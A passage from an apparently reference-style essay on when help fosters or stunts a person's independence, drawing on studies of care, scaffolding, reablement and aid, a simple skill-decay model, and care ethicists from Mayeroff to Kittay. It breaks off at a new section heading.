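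In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, the psychologist Christopher Green reported that the corrected difference had a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. His simpler test on the raw numbers also fell short, with a chi-square of 2.84 against the required 3.84. Hall goes too far in concluding that there was no true effect on mortality. On Green's numbers, the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high in the comparison group, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.85 to 6.7, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The deaths give no good reason to think that looking after a plant prolongs life.

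McKelvie replied that the deaths were a small part of the findings and that the rest of the work still seemed respectable. He is right that the correction does not change the original results on mood and activity, but the problem with the floors affects them too.

People can gain control over their lives without using less help. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* pools studies of how residents feel about their own autonomy. Residents who felt more autonomous had greater well-being and were a good deal more willing to rely on staff. Residents who felt ashamed of their impairments asked for less help. These are correlations, so good staff might produce both the sense of autonomy and the willingness to rely on them. Still, they are a reason not to count every refusal of help as a gain in independence. Ruth has not become more capable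 if she stops asking Martin for help because he sighs every time.

### Help that teaches

Teachers have to help without making themselves permanently necessary. *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) describes one way to do this, called scaffolding. A tutor helped 30 children aged three, four and five, one at a time, build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. She let each child do as much as possible alone. When a child got stuck, she might point out that two blocks did not fit, or show how one pair fit together.

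Wood and colleagues listed what such a tutor does. She interests the child in the task, cuts it down to a size the child can manage, keeps the child working towards the goal, points out the features that matter, controls the child's frustration, and demonstrates solutions. They noted that controlling frustration may make the child depend too much on the tutor. Scaffolding avoids this only if the tutor withdraws as the child improves.

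The 1976 study had no comparison group, so it could not show that the kind of tutoring it described worked best. Wood, Wood and Middleton (1978) later compared four ways of teaching three- and four-year-olds the same sort of task. Children learned best when the tutor gave more specific help after a failure and less specific help after a success, and they did more of the construction on their own afterwards.

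In *Inter-Group Helping Relations as Power Relations* (2002), the social psychologist Arie Nadler drew a related distinction between dependency-oriented help, which gives someone the full solution to a problem, and autonomy-oriented help, which gives them the tools to solve it themselves. Martin gives Ruth dependency-oriented help when he buttons her shirt. He would give her autonomy-oriented help if he bought her a buttonhook and spent ten minutes showing her how to use it with one hand.

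Nadler also thought that people with higher status could keep that status by giving dependency-oriented help. In experiments that he and Samer Halabi published in 2006, members of a lower-status group were especially reluctant to accept such help from a higher-status group when the difference in status seemed open to change. This adds to the account of inferred incompetence, because people may recognize what an offer of help implies about them and refuse it.

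Autonomy-oriented help is not always better. A man having a heart attack needs a full solution, and so does Ruth when the gas bill is due today. A tool also doesn't help someone who cannot learn to use it. The distinction matters most when a problem will recur and the person could learn to handle it.

Home-care services have tried to apply this idea under the name of reablement. A team visits an older person for a limited time, often up to twelve weeks, and helps them relearn the tasks that matter to them, rather than washing and dressing them indefinitely. A Cochrane review from 2016, *Time-Limited Home-Care Reablement Services*, found two suitable trials with 811 participants. After nine to twelve months, people who had reablement functioned slightly better than people who had usual home care, by about 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers normally call a small difference. The reviewers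 rated the evidence as very low in quality. Reablement may therefore help somewhat, but this evidence is too weak to justify promising governments that it will pay for itself.

Surroundings can also encourage or discourage independence. *A realist review of the contribution of person-centred cultures* draws on seven documents to argue that accessible, homely buildings and encouraging staff prompt nursing-home residents to keep doing things for themselves, and that this can ease depression. The New Zealand trial found the opposite effect on depression among residents with impaired cognition. Encouragement may feel like pressure to someone who can no longer do what is being asked.

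### Does giving people money make them dependent?

Aid to the very poor should be a good test of whether help generally weakens people. *A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor* (Banerjee et al., 2015) reports randomised trials with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. The trials tested "graduation" programmes, so called because they are meant to move households out of extreme poverty and then end. Each household received a productive asset, often livestock, along with training, regular coaching, some money or food for a limited period, and encouragement to save.

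A year after all this support had ended, the households were still consuming more than the comparison households, mostly because they earned more from their own work. In India, Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2021) still found gains ten years after the transfer. The main failure was in Honduras, partly because many households had received chickens that died of disease. The trials don't identify which part of the package produced the gains, but they show that a large amount of help over about two years can leave people better able to manage after it stops.

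The asset did not replace anything these families had been doing for themselves. A woman with no savings can be capable of raising goats but unable to buy the first one. Giving her a goat lets her do more, unlike dressing Ruth, which leaves Ruth doing less.

Cash is a harder case because it might replace wages. *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed seven randomised trials of government cash transfers in six developing countries and found no systematic evidence that the money reduced work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024), however, found that 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who got $50 a month.

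The reduction in work is real, but it is poor evidence of dependence. A father who drops one shift to be home with his children is relying on the money, but he can presumably pick the shift up again if the payments stop. To show dependence, researchers would have to find that recipients were less able to earn afterwards than they would have been without the money.

### How much help is too much?

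Help can replace practice or make it possible, so no single experiment could show that help in general weakens people. A small model can illustrate how the balance works when help replaces practice. The model is original to this reference, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Let $S$ be Ruth's skill, the share of her morning tasks that she can do alone. It lies between 0 and 1 and starts above 0. Martin does a share $h$ of the tasks. In each period Ruth gains skill from the tasks he leaves to her and loses skill through disuse on the ones he does:

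$$\Delta S = a(1-h)(1-S) - d\,h\,S$$

Here $a$ is how fast she learns from practice and $d$ is how fast she forgets. The factor $(1-S)$ means she has less left to learn as she improves, and the factor $S$ means she has less to lose as she declines.

Suppose Martin does exactly what she cannot do and no more, so that $h = 1-S$. This sounds like ideal help, since he never takes over a task that she can manage. The change in her skill becomes:

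$$\Delta S = (a-d)\,S(1-S)$$

She recovers completely if she learns faster than she forgets, and drifts towards complete dependence if she forgets faster than she learns. In both cases, Martin meets her need in full and never does too much by his own standard.

Now suppose he fills only a fraction $k$ of the gap, so that $h = k(1-S)$. Then:

$$\Delta S = (1-S)\,[\,a(1-k) - k(d-a)S\,]$$

When $d$ is greater than $a$, the expression in square brackets is zero at:

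$$S^* = \frac{a(1-k)}{k(d-a)}$$

If $S^*$ is below 1, Ruth's skill settles there. She reaches full skill only if $S^*$ is at least 1, which requires $k \le a/d$. Let $a = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, so that she forgets twice as fast as she learns. If Martin fills 80 per cent of the gap, her skill settles at 0.25 even if she starts at 0.6, in which case his help makes her worse. If he fills half the gap, her skill rises towards 1.

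When a helper cuts back, more of the person's tasks go undone at first. The unmet share is $(1-k)(1-S)$, the part of the gap that nobody fills. Suppose Ruth is at 0.25 and Martin is filling 80 per cent of the gap. The unmet share of her tasks is then 0.15, perhaps a skipped wash and an unopened letter. If he cuts back to half, the unmet share rises to 0.375. It takes about forty periods to fall back to 0.15, which is most of a year if a period is a week. Only after that is she better off than if he had changed nothing.

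These figures depend on Ruth learning as much from tasks she fails at as from tasks she completes. If she learned only from the ones she completed, filling half the gap would leave her skill unchanged, and filling 80 per cent would reduce it to zero. A good tutor avoids this problem by choosing tasks just beyond what the learner can do, and by giving help that raises $a$ instead of replacing practice. The model doesn't include such help. It also doesn't fit graduation programmes, which may give someone a goat but don't take over any of her tasks.

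The model also assumes that full recovery is possible. If the stroke has permanently damaged Ruth's arm, her recovery may have a limit well below 1, and withholding help beyond that point would make every day harder for her with no benefit. The model treats all unmet need as equally bad, although a crooked collar is trivial and a fall in the bath could kill her. Frustration might make her give up, which would lower $a$, and praise might raise it. The model also has no variable for what Ruth wants. She might well decide that doing up her own buttons is not worth forty bad weeks, and prefer to spend the effort on getting the accounts back.

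## Does good care aim at the independence of the person cared for?

If Ruth would rather get the accounts back than relearn to do up her buttons, whether Martin should keep pressing her about the buttons depends on what his care is supposed to achieve. Several care ethicists think care should help a person grow, or at least keep the abilities they have, and one of them held that help that holds a person back is not care.

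### Care as helping someone grow

Mayeroff (1971) argues in *On Caring* that caring for a person, in the most significant sense, means helping him grow. By growth he meant becoming more self-determining, choosing values based on one's own experience, and finding things of one's own to care about. The carer does not choose the direction of this growth. A father who decides that his son will be a surgeon and arranges the boy's life accordingly is moulding him, whereas a caring father watches where the boy is heading, helps him get there, and changes his approach if the help does not work.

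Mayeroff argued that a parent who prefers to keep a child dependent does not care for the child, however much the parent provides, and that it is wrong to say that such a parent cares "too much". But Mayeroff did not think that carers should always try to make themselves unnecessary. A psychotherapist's work ends when the patient can manage alone, whereas a parent teaches a child to look after himself without wanting the relationship to end.

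The philosopher Sara Ruddick started from the work of mothering, which she allowed that men could do too. According to Radical Philosophy's *Sara Ruddick, 1935–2011*, she held that a child demands three things of whoever does this work, which are to keep the child alive, foster its growth, and make it acceptable to a community. In *Maternal Thinking* (1989) she imagined a mother watching her child push a friend aside to get up a tree. The mother wants the child to come down before it falls, but she also wants it to become a good climber. She wants it to stop shoving people too, though a telling-off might spoil its pleasure in the race. Ruddick later thought it inevitable that the book had emphasised the "conflict, even battle" in parental life. Martin faces the same conflict when Ruth bathes, because always standing beside her will probably prevent a fall but will also keep her from ever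 bathing alone.

*Constructing Maternal Thinking* (2020) asks how anyone could generalise about mothering from one necessarily limited perspective. It points out, for instance, that among the Baloch, whose homeland spans parts of Pakistan, Iran and Afghanistan, survival may be so difficult that it eclipses the other two goals. This is a good reason not to blame a mother who has no time to pursue them, but it does not show that her child would not benefit from growing.

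The political theorist Daniel Engster asked for less than Mayeroff did. Under his 2007 definition, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, care includes helping people to meet vital biological needs, to "develop or maintain their basic capabilities", and to avoid or relieve unnecessary or unwanted pain. On this definition, a nurse who eases a dying man's pain is caring for him, whether or not he grows. Engster also thought that we should care for people "whenever possible by enabling them to care for themselves", as quoted in Stephanie Collins's *Care Ethics: The Four Key Claims*. Taken literally, this goes too far. Ruth can cook her own supper if she spends two hours on it, but she may have better uses for that time.

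Nel Noddings, a philosopher of education, put attention first. *Care Ethics, Caregiving and Global Caring* describes how a carer sets her own projects aside for a while to learn what the other person is going through, and is then moved to respond to the need they have expressed. A teacher who hopes that a boy will come to love algebra may learn by listening that he wants to repair motorcycles, and may then look for the algebra in gear ratios. Noddings and Mayeroff both tell the carer to follow the other person's lead, but their advice can differ. If Ruth asks Martin to dress her, Noddings gives him a reason to do it, while Mayeroff gives him a reason to ask whether she could manage it herself.

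The political theorist Joan Tronto was more interested in how carers find out that they are wrong. Her *Defining Care* (2008), an excerpt from her 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, divides care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. She imagined a volunteer bringing a hot meal to a woman who has trouble moving. The volunteer has another client waiting and could save time by feeding the woman, who may prefer to feed herself. Tronto asked whose view of the more pressing need should count for more, and left the question open. But a volunteer who ignores the woman's response will not know that the question exists, because feeding her will seem to have met her need.

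Tronto and Berenice Fisher defined care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. Tronto does not make growth part of care, so her work better supports the case for listening to people than the case for building up their abilities.

### An argument from a person's own powers

Despite these differences, one can build a short argument from materials that care ethicists share, though none of them puts it in this form:

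1. Care serves a person's good, as that person can come to see it.
2. That good includes exercising her own powers.
3. So care that needlessly stunts her powers fails as care.

The first premise rules out the father with the surgical ambitions. The words "can come to see" cover cases like a child who screams at the dentist but will probably be glad of her teeth at thirty. But people can come to see almost anything as good for them if someone works on them for long enough. After a year of being told she is tired, Ruth may sincerely believe that she is better off resting, and that belief would be a product of the treatment it is supposed to justify. Collins raises a similar worry about relationships, which people are often too enmeshed in to judge. She concludes that a relationship's value to someone depends partly on whether they value it and partly on whether it actually improves their life.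 The premise needs a similar addition. Ruth's agreement counts if she knows what else she could have and Martin has not worn her down.

Even with this addition, the premise has nothing to say about a person who will never form a view of her own good.

The second premise is false if it means that people should exercise all their powers, because nobody has time to. Some people like being waited on, and a retired miner who is happy for his daughter to do the cooking is not making a mistake about how to live. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a good life includes using some of one's powers, among them the power to decide which of the others are worth using. The miner used that power when he handed over the cooking, but Ruth never handed over the accounts. Martin took them on while she was ill and then kept them.

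Even if activity were not good in itself, Ruth would still have a practical reason to keep her abilities, because Martin could die before she does.

A carer stunts someone needlessly if he could have met the same need without the loss, at a burden both of them could reasonably bear. Martin has an excuse for buttoning Ruth's shirt when they are late for physiotherapy and she loses little practice, but not for doing it on three hundred ordinary mornings. The burden on the carer matters too, so a woman who dresses her father because her shift starts at seven isn't failing him, although they may need more help from somebody else.

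The conclusion is that such care "fails as care". Mayeroff would take this to mean that Martin does not care for Ruth at all, which is hard to believe of a man who has fed and washed his wife every day for a year. It is more accurate to say that he cares for her badly in one respect, which still gives him a reason to change.

### Lifelong dependence

Mayeroff saw that his view had an awkward consequence for people with extensive brain damage who cannot grow in any meaningful sense. He wrote that he could comfort such a person and take an interest in his welfare, but could not care for him in the sense of helping him grow.

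Eva Feder Kittay's daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability and will need help with eating, washing and almost everything else all her life. If care aims at independence, everyone who has looked after Sesha has either fallen short of that aim or done something less than caring, and Sesha herself seems to have missed the point of being human. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that the fault lies with the theory. Everyone begins life dependent, most people will be dependent again, and some always are. A moral theory built for healthy adults, with the others added later as special cases, leaves out a large part of every human life, as well as the people who do the caring. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay held that even egalitarian theories of justice rest on unacknowledged practices of care.

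Kittay kept Ruddick's three demands but changed what it means to foster growth, since Sesha's development was not going to lead to independence. She tells a story about Peggy, who looked after Sesha for many years. Early on, Peggy was trying some walking exercises with the little girl in Central Park, without success. Exhausted, she put Sesha back in the stroller and sat down on a bench. Then she noticed Sesha's head moving from side to side and realized she was watching a leaf fall. Peggy decided that from then on they would do things Sesha's way, slowly. She still tried to help Sesha develop, but no longer judged a day by the exercise sheet. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett, 2023) quotes Kittay's later work, in which meeting needs is a means and the end is "to promote the flourishing of the cared-for".

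Alasdair MacIntyre reached a similar view from the study of virtue. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) he complained that moral philosophers usually write as if their readers had never been ill, and discuss disabled people as "them". He thought everyone has a place on a single scale of disability and moves along it during life. Aristotle admired a great-souled man who is ashamed to receive benefits. MacIntyre thought such a man was deceived about himself, and that people need virtues for receiving help as well as for giving it. He did value one kind of independence, the ability to reason for oneself about how to live, which good parents and teachers develop in children. But children gain it only because others give them far more than they can repay, and adults still need friends to correct them. Some people will never reason in this way, and he thought we owe them care without calculating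 what they might give back.

Kittay and MacIntyre show that good care does not always aim at self-sufficiency, and that dependence can last a lifetime without anyone having failed. Mayeroff's remark about brain damage should be dropped. The argument about stunted powers holds up better, because Sesha's carers did not make her dependent by helping too much, and a lazy carer could still stunt her by leaving her in front of a wall. But its first premise needs to change, because Sesha cannot form a view of her whole good, so her carers have to go by what delights her, what she resists and what calms her.

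Accepting dependence too early is also dangerous. Institutions used to assume that people with cognitive disabilities could learn almost nothing, so they barely taught them, and the residents' lack of skills then seemed to confirm the assumption. A carer can't be sure that nobody is at fault for a person's dependence until that person has had a real chance to learn.

### How "dependency" became a term of blame

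Lifelong dependence can look like failure, partly because the meaning of "dependent" has changed. Nancy Fraser and Linda Gordon traced the word's history in *A Genealogy of Dependency* (1994). In England before industrialisation, a dependent person was someone who made a living by working for someone else. Most people did, so the word described their rank and carried no particular shame. An independent man had enough property to live without working.

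As wage labour spread, working men claimed to be independent because they earned wages. "Dependency" came to describe the people excluded from waged work or its privileges. Fraser and Gordon named three such figures: the pauper, the slave or colonial native, and the housewife. Observers increasingly attributed the dependency of paupers, slaves and colonial natives to their supposed character. During the twentieth century wives won legal rights and more of them took jobs, until there was hardly any respectable way for an American adult to be dependent. By the 1980s the word brought to mind a single mother on welfare, whom many white Americans pictured as black, and psychiatrists had added "dependent personality disorder" to their manual.

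A word for a relation between people had thus become a word for a defect in one of them. This makes it easy to overlook the other person's dependence. An executive may rely on others to wash his shirts and collect his children from school, and people will still call him independent. Tronto observes that powerful people do not want to admit that they depend on those who care for them, while others consider "welfare mothers" lazy because they are dependent.

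The history gives carers a reason to ask why they want someone to be independent. Martin might push Ruth to dress herself because it would let her do more with her day, or because he is embarrassed when the neighbours see him doing up her coat. But the history does not show that dependence is harmless, since Ruth would be worse off if she lost her skills, whatever her dependence was called.

### Control over one's help

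Disabled activists shifted the question from how much help a person uses to who controls it. Around 1980, residents of Le Court, a residential home in Hampshire, England, began a campaign called Project 81. Some of them had very little movement in their arms or legs. Public authorities were already paying for their places in the home, and the residents asked instead for money to hire assistants and live in their own houses. Several moved out in the following years. The law did not then let councils give people cash for this purpose, so the money had to go through a third party. In 1996 Parliament allowed councils to make direct payments.

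A council assesses what help a person needs and then gives him the money to buy it. He can recruit, train and dismiss his own assistants. A man who cannot get out of bed unaided can decide to get up at half past five to catch a train, whereas in a care home he might have to wait until the rota reached him. He still needs as much lifting as before, but he no longer depends on a single supplier that can decide when he gets up.

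Tronto divides care into phases, and in a note she suggests that disabled people may want to take responsibility for meeting their own needs while somebody else does the physical work. She adds that many carers think they are better suited to decide which needs to meet.

She also points out that money does not meet a need until someone does the work of turning it into help. With direct payments, the disabled person does much of that work, such as running a payroll and finding a replacement when an assistant is ill. Some people would rather let the council arrange everything, and making that choice can also be a way of exercising control. A council can also cut the payment, which leaves the person in full control of too few hours of help. Control over help is also partly control over the helper, who is often a poorly paid woman. Kittay would want to protect that woman's interests from her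 employer as well as from the state.

The idea of independence as control is harder to apply to a person who cannot direct an assistant. The 1996 law required recipients to be able to manage the payments, alone or with help. A later change in England allowed a suitable person to receive the money for someone who lacked the capacity to consent. Suppose a mother hires assistants for her son by watching which of them makes him smile. His preferences affect who washes him, but she interprets the smiles and has preferences of her own. Kittay's objection to self-sufficiency therefore applies to control as well. It applies less severely because more people can show what they like than can live without help.

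### Four people and one formula

One possible compromise is that good care aims at the greatest capacity and control the person can have. This allows for lifelong dependence and respects the activists' point, but it creates problems when applied to particular people.

Even though Ruth is recovering, building her greatest capacity can conflict with giving her control. Reaching that capacity might require forty weeks of practice with buttons, but she may choose to spend those weeks on the banking app. Mayeroff's advice about adults seems right. Martin can give her information, suggest alternatives and point out consequences, while remembering that the decision is hers. Her choice should settle which capacities matter, unless she is refusing to practise something only because he has convinced her that she would fail.

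A four-year-old given as much control as possible would eat biscuits for supper. Mayeroff thought that parents should let children make decisions in proportion to their experience, and should make the other decisions in a way that strengthens the child's judgment for later. The aim of care therefore has to cover the child's whole life. But aiming for the greatest possible capacity over a lifetime could justify drilling her on the violin from breakfast until bed. Parents should instead aim for enough capacity for her to direct her own life, and leave time for play, because an afternoon spent jumping in a puddle is good for her even if she learns nothing from it.

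Harold, a retired bus driver, has progressive dementia, and nothing his wife does will reverse it. In the first year she labels the kitchen cupboards. Later she holds up two shirts instead of opening the wardrobe, and later still she picks one and watches whether he pushes it away. She gives more help each year, whereas a good tutor gives less, and this help lets him keep deciding for as long as he can. She could also push him too hard to decide and leave him depressed, as the New Zealand care-home programme seems to have done to some residents. Eventually Harold will not choose between shirts at all. It will still be good care for her to sit with him and hold his hand, though this will have nothing to do with capacity or control.

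The fourth person is an adult with a profound cognitive disability, like Sesha. She has some control, since she can turn away from a spoon or brighten at one piece of music and not another, and her carers should notice when she does. But developing the greatest capacity open to her might require daily exercises that she hates, for a movement she will seldom use. Enjoyment and affection are much of what makes her life go well, and the formula leaves them out.

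The formula therefore needs amending to cover all four cases, but the more modest conclusion about stunted powers already covers them. It would be wrong to do Ruth's accounts without asking her, to go on tying the shoes of a girl who could learn, to dress Harold while he can still dress himself, or to spoon-feed a woman who can hold the spoon. Respect for a person's independence always limits how others should care for her. Building her independence becomes an aim of care when she wants it or, like a child, will need it.

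### Does help count as care if the person resents it?

If Martin puts his hands in his pockets while Ruth struggles with a sleeve, she may think he is being cruel. Noddings and Kittay would then deny that he is caring for her, because they hold that help is care only if the recipient takes it as care. Bennett quotes Noddings's definition, which says that two people are in a caring relation if and only if the first cares for the second and the second recognises this.

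Noddings points out that mothers wear themselves out when their infants cannot respond, and that teachers suffer in the same way. This is important, but it shows only that a response helps carers to carry on. It doesn't show that they weren't caring when they got no response. Her definition is also hard to apply, because she counts so many things as a response, including "a general glow of well-being". And she seems to treat caring as a matter of degree when she says that it has been "only partly actualized" if the recipient is too paranoid to recognise anybody's kindness.

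Kittay compares caring to finding or curing, which a person has done only if they succeed. On this view, someone who lovingly waters a plant with what turns out to be vinegar has not cared for it. Bennett replies that a doctor can cure a comatose patient's pneumonia without the patient knowing, and that people, unlike plants, can gain something from seeing that another person is trying. The plant example is poor evidence that care must be recognised by its recipient, because a plant recognises nothing even when it gets water. The example shows at most that care must do some good.

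Even that may be too strict. Collins imagines two people who each find an injured dog and drive it to a vet, an example Bennett repeats. One gets stuck in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. It would be odd to say that only the other one cared for a dog. Steyl (2019), in *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care*, avoids this by defining care as an action that aims at needs bound up with a person's flourishing, so it can fail and still be care. Bennett prefers to distinguish care, good care and optimal care, and would drop talk of success altogether. On either proposal, Martin can be caring for Ruth while she glares at him, and her glare can still be evidence that he is doing it badly.

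The dispute matters most for help that someone resents now and values later. Suppose Ruth is furious about Martin's help in March and grateful for it in September. On Noddings's definition, there was no caring relation in March. Kittay wrote that actions the other person has not taken up as care are "not yet" care, so perhaps Martin's help became care in September. But if Ruth had died in July, the same help would never have been care. It is simpler to say that Martin was caring for her all along, though in March neither of them could be sure how well.

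However, dropping the recognition requirement removes a protection, because anyone who bullies a dependent person can say that she will thank him one day. Even if she did, that would not prove him right, since people adjust to what they cannot change, and those who never forgave their helpers may no longer be available to ask. Some people who had left income management in Australia credited it with teaching them to handle money, but this does not show that the government was entitled to impose it.

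Kittay also argued that people may have a duty to receive care graciously. This has some merit, because carers are easily hurt and often exhausted. But if Ruth pretends to like help she hates, Martin loses his best evidence of whether he is helping her. Tronto's fourth phase works only if the person receiving care is free to complain.

Martin can get some of that evidence in advance. On a Sunday, when neither of them is in a hurry, he can ask Ruth whether she wants him to wait ten minutes before helping with the shirt, even if she swears at him. He can also ask what she will say when she really means stop. If she agrees to the wait, her anger on Monday morning is part of a plan that she chose and can end. If she says no, he should button the shirt and ask her about the bank.

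## Is there a duty to foster independence, and how far does it reach?

Suppose Ruth asks Martin to teach her the banking app, and he says he would rather go on paying the bills himself. He may be wronging her or just being less kind than he could be, depending on whether he has a duty to help her need him less. There are four arguments for such a duty, and they differ in which helpers they apply to and how much effort they can justify.

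### An interest in being less exposed

One argument starts from Goodin's own principle:

1. A protector must guard the interests of someone who is especially vulnerable to his actions and choices.
2. Being less vulnerable to him is one of her interests.
3. So he must help to make her less vulnerable to him, as well as treating her well in the meantime.

The second premise is not true of everyone. An airline passenger is completely exposed to the pilot for three hours and has no interest in learning to fly. Ruth will be exposed to Martin for years, in most of what she does in a day, and she would be stranded if he had a stroke himself. The premise is more plausible the more the helper controls and the more is at stake, which is also how Goodin measured vulnerability.

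Goodin's conditions for exploitation (unequal power, real need, a single supplier, and a supplier with discretion) help identify the dependencies he thought we should eliminate. Since all four must hold, removing any one prevents exploitation. Martin can protect Ruth by never taking advantage of her, but he can also reduce her dependence by arranging things so that he couldn't take advantage of her. He could make their power more equal by leaving her in sole charge of something he needs, such as the car insurance. A buttonhook would reduce her need for help, a paid carer on Thursdays would mean he was no longer her only source of help, and a bank card of her own would end his discretion over her pension.

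Of these changes, only the buttonhook makes Ruth more self-sufficient. Goodin's account therefore gives Martin a good reason to reduce her dependence on him, but little reason to teach her a task instead of hiring someone else to do it.

The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argued that Goodin's principle identifies who is responsible only where someone already depends on a particular person, a gap that Susan Dodds discusses in her chapter of Mackenzie and colleagues' collection. Thousands of people in Ruth's town could show her how to use a banking app, so in Walker's terms she has "vulnerability-in-principle" to all of them, but her "dependency-in-fact" is on Martin. This gap is a serious problem for a theory of what we owe to strangers, but not for a duty to foster independence, which concerns people who already depend on a particular helper.

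Walker also argued that societies make people vulnerable by the way they assign responsibility for care. Children are especially vulnerable to their own parents because laws and customs put parents in charge of them. Similarly, if the hospital sent Ruth home assuming her husband would cope, it helped make him her only supplier and should help find her another.

### Having caused the dependence

People who leave someone worse off should help to put it right. Martin dressed Ruth for a year when she didn't need it, which left her less able to dress herself, so he should help her regain that ability. This holds even if he did nothing blameworthy. A surgeon who saws through a patient's breastbone to reach her heart does nothing wrong, but he must still wire the bone back together.

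The surgeon's case also counts against Goodin's view that it makes no difference how a vulnerability arose. Any competent surgeon could close the patient's chest, but the one who opened it would need a very good reason to leave the job to somebody else.

Martin's duty on this ground extends only to what he caused. Nobody can say exactly how much of Ruth's present difficulty comes from the stroke and how much from the year without practice, though a few weeks of exercises would give some idea. He would also owe her less if she had asked him to dress her knowing what it would do, but neither of them knew. His ignorance excuses the first year, but not the second if he now knows better.

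The causal argument also gives Martin a reason to restore Ruth's ability to use her fingers. A paid carer would end her dependence on him but would not restore that ability.

### Autonomy as something others support

The argument from relational autonomy can be put like this:

1. Being able to direct one's own life is an important part of living well.
2. People develop and keep this ability only with support from others.
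3. So others owe people this support, and not just freedom from interference.

Needing something doesn't by itself give another person a duty to provide it. A man may need a kidney to live without his cousin owing him one. Mackenzie argues that social conditions are unjust if they thwart people's self-direction, and that the state must create institutions that foster it. Her argument gives Ruth a stronger claim on her council for rehabilitation than on Martin for his evenings.

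But some of the support has to come from people close to Ruth. Mackenzie treats autonomy as a status as well as a capacity, so to lead a self-directed life, a person needs others to recognise her as able to. Her example is an employee whose boss and coworkers constantly abuse him because of his race, who will probably find it hard to keep his self-respect and trust in himself at work. Martin hasn't abused Ruth, but he has stopped asking her what she thinks. He could easily ask her which bill to pay first, which a council can't do for him.

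Mackenzie accepts that nobody can restore the agency of some people, such as those with the most profound cognitive impairments. She wants their carers to concentrate on meeting their physical, social and emotional needs.

### When the helper gains

A helper who gains from someone's dependence has a reason to prolong it. If the dependent person also trusts the helper to judge how much help she needs, she may not notice when he prolongs it. So he should tell her what he stands to gain and let somebody else check his judgment.

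A private physiotherapist might charge Ruth £60 a session and decide after each one whether she needs another. If he sees her thirty times when twelve sessions would have done as much good, she pays £1,080 for eighteen unnecessary sessions. She is still better off than if she had never met him, but he may have exploited her, as a shop might exploit its customers by doubling the price of its shovels in a blizzard.

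The precautions are worth taking even though a financial interest does not show that a helper has done anything wrong. They take little effort. Plenty of physiotherapists discharge their patients as soon as they can, but a patient can't easily tell an honest physiotherapist from a greedy one. This argument applies strongly to anyone who earns a living from being needed, but barely to Martin, who gains almost nothing.

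### Five duties

Together these arguments support several duties. The table lists them by how often a helper has a good excuse for neglecting them, from seldom to often.

| Duty | Main support | What can cancel or outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to create needless dependence | All four arguments | The person knowingly asks for the help anyway |
| To disclose dependence as it forms | Autonomy; the helper's gain | She has said that she would rather not know |
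| To keep exit open | Protection; autonomy; the helper's gain | Serious and immediate danger to her |
| To help her become more independent when she asks | Causation; protection; autonomy | A heavy burden on the helper, or someone better placed to do it |
| To build her capacity unasked | Causation; for children, also protection and autonomy | A competent adult's refusal |

Even avoiding needless dependence takes some effort. Letting Ruth dress herself takes sixteen minutes longer each morning, or about 97 hours a year, though a retired man can usually spare the time.

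Disclosure takes less effort. In the fourth month, Martin could have told Ruth that she had not done up a button for weeks and might be losing the skill. She might have told him to keep helping, but she would have known what she was agreeing to.

Martin must not turn the neighbour away or hide the bank password, because Ruth has to remain able to leave his care. Finding and paying for another carer takes much more effort, so he has less of a duty to do that unless Ruth asks. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people's complaints carry more weight when they could leave. If Ruth could easily get her supper elsewhere, Martin might listen when she says that six o'clock is too early. Hirschman added that people who can leave easily may not bother to complain at all, but Ruth is far from being able to leave easily.

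When Ruth asks for lessons on the app, Martin would need a good reason to refuse. The philosopher Sarah Clark Miller, whose work Mackenzie and colleagues discuss, thinks that caring for someone involves understanding the goals she has set herself, adopting them as one's own and advancing them. On that account, paying Ruth's bills promptly isn't enough if she wants to pay them herself. But if Martin is a terrible teacher and every lesson ends in an argument, he can drive her to a class at the library instead.

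Small children ask for almost none of what their parents teach them, such as how to tell the time. But with a competent adult who knows what she is losing, the duty is only to offer to teach her. The duty is larger if she has not asked because her helper convinced her that she would fail. If Martin did that to Ruth, he should offer more than once and suggest starting with something she will probably manage, like checking the balance.

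### What professional codes require

Fineman points out that some relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or teacher and student, are necessarily unequal, and asks how people can justly divide power and responsibility in them. Professional codes are one attempt to do so.

In 1995 the American Counseling Association's code required counsellors to avoid fostering dependent counselling relationships. The 2014 edition omits that sentence but requires counsellors to end counselling when a client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by continuing. The American Psychological Association has almost the same rule for therapists. A counsellor who goes on seeing a recovered client every week because they enjoy each other's company would break both rules.

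But the rule about stopping is weaker than the older sentence, which has been dropped. Suppose a man has talked over every decision with his counsellor for six years and can no longer choose a sofa without her. He still needs her help, so the first part of the rule gives her no reason to stop. She has to recognise his dependence as a harm before the rule gives her one, whereas under the older wording she had to avoid causing that dependence.

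The code of America's National Association of Social Workers covers more of the duties in the table. Under the 2021 version, social workers should explain the risks of a service, reasonable alternatives to it, and the client's right to withdraw consent. They should respect and promote clients' self-determination. They should end services that clients no longer need, but take reasonable steps not to abandon clients who still need them.

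All these codes leave much to the practitioner's judgment, including whether a client needs another hour, even though the practitioner may charge by the hour. Clients are free to leave, but those who have stopped trusting their own judgment are unlikely to do so. It would be safer for a colleague with no stake in the fees to review long cases.

Teachers have long thought that they should make themselves unnecessary. C. S. Lewis, who taught at Oxford for decades, wrote in *The Four Loves* (1960) that we teach children so that they will soon not need our teaching. He described a devoted tutor, Dr Quartz, whose pupils admired him and loved to visit him in the evenings. Sooner or later each pupil disagreed with him, and from then on he was always too busy to see that pupil. He made no money from their dependence, but he wanted their admiration enough to punish them for outgrowing him.

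### Adults who would rather depend

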